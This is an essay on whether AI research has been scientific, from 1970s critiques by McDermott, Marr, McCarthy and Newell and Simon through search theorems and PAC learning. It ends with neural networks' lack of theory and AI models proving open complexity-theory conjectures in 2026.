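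The charge that AI was unscientific mixes two faults, a lack of theorems and a lack of claims that a test could show to be false. Theorists mostly minded the lack of theorems, but the lack of testable claims is more serious, since a field can be a science with very few theorems, as biology and geology are.

### Complaints from inside the field

Some of the sharpest criticism came from AI researchers. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". His best-known complaint was about the names researchers gave to parts of their programs. These names don't affect how a program runs, but if a researcher calls the main part of his program UNDERSTAND, he and others will tend to believe that it understands. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics"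 and advised the researcher to call the part G0034 instead, and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

McDermott remarked that the name "General Problem Solver", for example, had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction", although by 1976 the initials GPS meant only "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles" (quoted in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*).

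Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same fault in the names of later tests. Programs outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and journalists reported that machines now understood language better than people. But programs can find the right answers on many such tests by using accidental patterns in the data. Language models have become much better at reading since 2021, but a test's name still isn't evidence of what the test measures.

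McDermott also made fun of researchers who wrote version I of a program, listed its shortcomings, and then behaved as if they had written version II. The programmer Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, who recommended the essay 33 years later, points out that this holds up further research, because a problem that looks solved is a poor choice for the next student. McDermott admitted to all these faults himself, and ended by expressing his "faith", without offering evidence, that other fields would turn out to have equally bad ones.

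David Marr, a British neuroscientist at MIT's AI laboratory, tried to define what a result in AI would be. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, required a particular problem, a theory of what a solution has to compute and why, an algorithm that computes it, and a demonstration that the algorithm works. He called such a theory a Type 1 theory, and his example was the mathematics of splitting a signal into pure frequencies. Engineers use several algorithms for this, some on computers and some with lenses, but the theory is the same for all of them. Because nobody will ever have to work out the theory again, he thought a result in AI could be as permanent as one in mathematics.

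Some problems may not have a simple theory. Marr's best candidate was predicting how a protein, a long chain of small molecules, folds into its final shape. Many forces act on the chain at once, and a simplified theory that left any of them out would probably go wrong at some stage. The only explanation would be a large set of processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr called this a Type 2 theory. Such a theory is interesting only if it works, because it has no other possible virtue.

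Most early AI failed by these standards. Marr judged that the famous programs, including SHRDLU and Slagle's calculus program, were either too simple to be interesting as Type 1 theories or performed too badly to count as Type 2. He also thought Newell and Simon's later models of human problem solving imitated people without explaining anything. But he did not consider the early work a waste, because researchers had learned that the "first 20 obvious ideas" about intelligence were too simple or wrong, and programs like Slagle's had led to MACSYMA, an algebra system that people actually used. The mistake was to overrate these programs, which he blamed partly on outside pressure for early results.

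John McCarthy described this pressure in the same year, in a draft reply to three colleagues' survey of the field. The survey listed the field's achievements in one paragraph each. *Comments on "The State of Technology in Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1977) compared this to a scene in a Western in which the villains make a man dance by shooting at his feet, with each paragraph as one leap. McCarthy complained that sponsors now expected three breakthroughs a year from every project, and that a project aimed only at discovering facts could not get support "except as a sideline". Researchers therefore built complete systems that could answer questions in English and explain themselves, which made good demonstrations but led to superficial work. He estimated that the field was 95% experimental and 5% theoretical, and thought the theoretical share should be about 20%.

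Sponsors were not solely to blame for researchers' habit of relying on demonstrations. The habit formed before ARPA began to demand quick results, and GPS and SHRDLU both date from that earlier period.

### Programs as experiments

Newell and Simon gave the best defence of working without theorems when they accepted the Turing Award in October 1975. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975) argues that computer science is an experimental subject and that every new program is an experiment. It compares the field's main ideas to the germ theory of disease, which has no proof and many exceptions but helps doctors know what kind of cause to look for.

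Newell and Simon's own equivalent was the "physical symbol system hypothesis", which holds that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence, and that anything generally intelligent is such a machine. They said that this was not a theorem and "could indeed be false".

It is hard to see what could have disproved Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis. They claimed only that a large enough symbol system *can* be organised to be intelligent, so they could always say that a failed program was too small or badly organised. Their definition of a symbol system was also so broad that it covered nearly any general-purpose computer. Even a neural network arguably fits the definition if it runs on such a computer.

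Newell and Simon also answered the complaint about a lack of controlled tests. They said nobody needs to build a hundred copies of a theorem-proving program to show statistically that it has not overcome the combinatorial explosion. Researchers can look inside the program, run it a few times and find the flaw. This is true of failures, but establishing a success takes much more, because a program that works on a few problems its author picked may fail on the next one. Newell and Simon came close to admitting this when they discussed how well heuristic search had done. "Success can be guaranteed by setting aspiration levels low," they said, and failure by setting them high.

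The lecture did contain one testable claim. Newell and Simon reported, as an important finding from research on chess programs, that brute-force search had become a much less promising way to play good chess. One of the strongest programs of the time, from Northwestern University, had already gone back to examining every legal move, and Deep Blue later beat Kasparov largely by brute force. Newell and Simon's finding was wrong, but a science needs testable claims, and games between programs and people refuted this one without a theorem.

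### Theorems about search

AI did have some theorems. In 1965 the logician Alan Robinson published a method of proof called resolution, which needs only one rule. The rule lets a program conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". To prove a statement, the program assumes it is false and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

The host must invite Ann or Bob, and she must invite Carol if she invites Ann. To prove that Bob or Carol will be at the party, the program assumes that neither will. It then combines the host's two rules to get "Bob or Carol". The assumption rules out Bob, which leaves Carol, and it also rules out Carol, which leaves nothing and gives the contradiction.

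Robinson proved that resolution is complete. If a conclusion follows from the premises, a program that keeps applying resolution in every possible way will eventually find a proof, even in logic that includes "every" and "some". But the search may take longer than anyone can wait, and if the conclusion does not follow, the program may run forever. Newell and Simon thought such guarantees had even done harm. Theorem-proving researchers resisted heuristics that might destroy completeness, while their programs kept failing because of the combinatorial explosion.

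The route-finding method A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, has a more useful guarantee. For each place it has reached, A* adds the distance travelled to an estimate of the distance left, and it always continues from the place with the lowest total. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a shortest route if the estimate is never too high. The straight-line distance meets this condition, because no road is shorter than a straight line.

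To prove this, suppose A* is about to accept a 100-kilometre route when a 95-kilometre route exists. Consider the first town on the shorter route that A* has reached but not yet continued from. The distance to that town plus the estimate from there cannot be more than 95 kilometres, because the estimate is never too high. A* always continues from the place with the lowest total, so it would have continued from that town before accepting the 100-kilometre route.

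So a heuristic can come with a guarantee. The theorem guarantees that A* finds the shortest route, but not that it finds it quickly. For example, an estimate of zero everywhere also meets the theorem's condition, and A* then searches exactly as Dijkstra's older algorithm does.

The third well-known result is Knuth and Moore's 1975 analysis of alpha-beta search, which lets chess programs skip moves that cannot matter. If a program has found a move that keeps the game even, and then sees that another move would let the opponent win a rook, it can skip the opponent's other replies to that second move. Knuth and Moore proved that with b choices per move and a search d moves deep, where d is even, the program must evaluate 2b^(d/2) − 1 final positions in the best case, instead of b^d, and that no method guaranteed to get the same answer can evaluate fewer. With 30 choices and eight moves, the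 best case is 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion, which takes a computer that checks 1,000 positions a second 27 minutes instead of 21 years.

Alpha-beta gives the full saving only if the program always examines the best move first, and a program that could do that would not need to search. But good guesses about which move is best achieve much of the saving, and alpha-beta never changes the result of the search.

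In 1975 Newell and Simon called the mathematical support for their search methods minuscule, and these theorems do little to change that. They establish properties of search methods, but give no reason to think that a machine that searches well will be intelligent.

### Valiant's definition of learning

Learning was the first part of AI's larger ambition that theorists brought into their own field. In 1984 Leslie Valiant, a British complexity theorist at Harvard, defined what it means for a machine to learn from examples. The learner sees random examples with the right answers and must find, in a reasonable amount of time, a rule that is probably approximately correct. This means that with high probability the rule is wrong on only a small fraction of new examples from the same source.

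This definition lets us calculate how many examples are enough. Suppose a botanist describes plants by 20 features, each present or absent, and recognises a species by a rule such as "opposite leaves and no hairs". In any such rule, a feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. The machine picks one that fits all the examples it has seen, and we need to calculate how likely that rule is to be a bad one.

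Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of plants. It gets one random example right with a probability of less than 1 − ε, and m examples in a row with a probability of less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is itself less than e^(−εm). If there are N rules, the chance that any bad one fits all m examples is less than N × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

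In the botanist's case, ln N is about 22. For a 99% chance of learning a rule that is wrong on at most 5% of plants, the machine needs (22.0 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 530 examples. It can therefore learn the rule without seeing most of the more than one million possible combinations of features. With 40 features there are a trillion combinations, but about 970 examples are enough.

The machine can also find its rule quickly, by starting with every possible condition and crossing out those that at least one example of the species violates. For more complicated kinds of rules, such as those that small neural networks represent, the examples may be just as informative, but nobody knows a fast way to find a rule that fits them all.

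Floyd had objected to the parser program because nobody could tell him which grammars it would handle. Valiant's definition lets a researcher answer this kind of question about a learning program before running it. The answer depends on the assumptions that the right rule is among those the machine considers and that new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

### Neural networks without a theory

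Theory of this kind did not indicate how well neural networks would work. One can apply the formula roughly to GPT-3 by counting every setting of its 175 billion weights as a possible rule. If each weight takes up 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion rules, and an error of 5% would require about 39 trillion examples. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion pieces of text. The formula does not show that GPT-3 must fail, because that many examples would be enough but may not be necessary, and so it is useless for predicting how well GPT-3 works.

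In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took 50,000 small pictures, replaced the correct labels with random ones, and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also recognised new pictures well. Even with better arithmetic, a theory that considers only what a network can fit therefore cannot explain why it learns anything general.

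Researchers learned from tests, rather than theorems, that neural networks worked. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s, it gave rival groups the same recordings to train their systems on, then tested the systems on new recordings. The groups' scores could therefore be compared, unlike those of Harpy and its rivals. Other fields copied the method. In a 2012 competition to recognise objects in photographs, the organisers kept the correct answers for the test pictures secret. A neural network from Toronto had an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the best system of any other kind. No theorem supported this result, but the winners had not chosen the pictures used to test their system.

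Protein folding followed the same pattern. In an independent contest held every two years, research groups predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold predicted most of them about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. AlphaFold predicts the final shape and not the motion of the chain, so it is not quite the theory Marr had in mind. But he seems to have been right that the problem would be solved by a large system valued mainly because it works.

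Developers can even make precise forecasts without a theory. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as it is trained with more computing. Before finishing GPT-4 in 2023, the company forecast the model's error rate from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, and the forecast was accurate. The curve is a pattern found in measurements, like many early laws of physics. It could have failed to hold for GPT-4, and it may fail for later models.

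Theorists have since explained some of this. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued in 2025 that neural networks are less mysterious than people think. He said that a network's performance on new data depends on how simple its learned rule is, rather than on how many rules it could represent. If a program can compress the trained network into a short description, a formula much like the botanist's guarantees that the network will do nearly as well on new data as on old. The same year, Marc Finzi and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to derive guarantees for large language models. They found that the gap between performance on old and new text should shrink as models and their training data grow together.

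But such a guarantee comes after training. Nobody can use it to predict what a network will learn, or to explain why training finds a simple rule when so many complicated ones would fit. Nor is it a reason to expect that a model trained to predict text will be able to write a proof. In December 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still wrote that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do", in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He gave this as an example of how little anyone understands about computation in general. To prove that P is not equal to NP, someone would have to show, among many other things, that no setting of a network's weights could solve an NP-complete problem efficiently.

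### Theorems proved by machines

By then these networks were proving theorems that theorists had failed to prove for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns sets of equations that each give the difference between two unknowns on a clock with a fixed number of hours. The conjecture was that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is as hard as any NP-complete problem. It implies that for many practical problems, our best approximate methods are the best possible.

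Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions to the proof. She thought it read as if someone on psychedelics had written it, and called part of it "alien craziness". A computer had checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that machines can verify, so its correctness was hardly in doubt, but nobody understood it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that by the end of the month she had studied it with Khot and others, with help from an AI model, and was giving talks that offered her "mental map" of it.

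The most important result for complexity theory followed on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof that VP is not equal to VNP. OpenAI also proved it. The V stands for Valiant, who posed the problem in the 1970s, before he turned to learning. The problem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of more than two billion billion products. A shortcut computes the determinant in only thousands of steps, because the minus signs make most of the work cancel.

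Anthropic's model proved that the permanent has no such shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n, though far slower than 2ⁿ. Fortnow called the result, "for now", the most important of the year in his field, and added that this meant a lot in 2026. It does not settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof that settles that question in his lifetime "by man or machine".

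As recently as August, some theorists were unimpressed by AI's work on the permanent. A model had slightly improved the best known lower bound, but one reader told Aaronson that it had merely applied a method from the 1980s and that "we didn't learn any new ideas". Another saw little reason to think the work would lead to VP ≠ VNP. In the comments on *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson asked why the bound had been stuck for decades if improving it was so easy. The readers may have been right about the August result, but the November proof took a different approach. It also made almost no use of algebraic geometry, which the best-known human attempt at the problem had relied on.

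AI systems proved these theorems, but the theorems are not about AI, so they do not supply the theory that critics found missing. They do show that a method without guarantees can produce results that are certain. The model guesses, and Lean rejects any guess that is wrong. Even Parnas was willing to trust heuristics used in this way. OpenAI's release also reported how many problems the model had tried, which most early demonstrations did not. The model made progress on about one in eleven.

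AI models also helped refute some conjectures that theorists had believed. Many theorems in complexity theory have the form "if this conjecture is true, then that problem is hard", and people trusted the conjectures because years of effort had failed to refute them. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Williams used an idea from an Anthropic model to do it in about n^1.9992. Another was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the belief that satisfiability is hard. Aaronson reported later that month that an OpenAI model had refuted it with a slightly faster method. Neither method is practical, but the theorems that depended on these conjectures have lost their main premise. Dijkstra had contrasted AI's softness with a "cruelly hard" computing science, yet part of that science,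 like Newell and Simon's hypothesis, rested on many attempts that had not yet produced a counterexample.

Theorists disagree about what is left for them to do. Aaronson doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. In a dinner conversation he reconstructed for Computational Complexity, Fortnow admitted he could not get excited about reading the new proofs. He said people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving something else, and now they could ask a machine to do that too.

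Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra made a more hopeful proposal in a guest post on Aaronson's blog in September. They want the main theory conferences to accept short papers that introduce new definitions, questions or explanations, with a Lean file in place of the proofs. Reviewers would ignore how hard the theorems had been to prove. They also suggest treating each theorem that a machine proves as an experimental data point and looking for patterns among them. To explain why this would still be theory, they imagine a machine in 1965 that could determine whether any given problem has a fast algorithm. People would still have wanted to know why some problems have one and others do not, and the theory of NP-completeness would still have been worth inventing.

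In autumn 2026, Aaronson taught a course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. In *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026), he describes alignment as a field with "no accepted body of mathematical theory". He ran the course like a humanities seminar, in which a student presented a reading and everyone argued about it.
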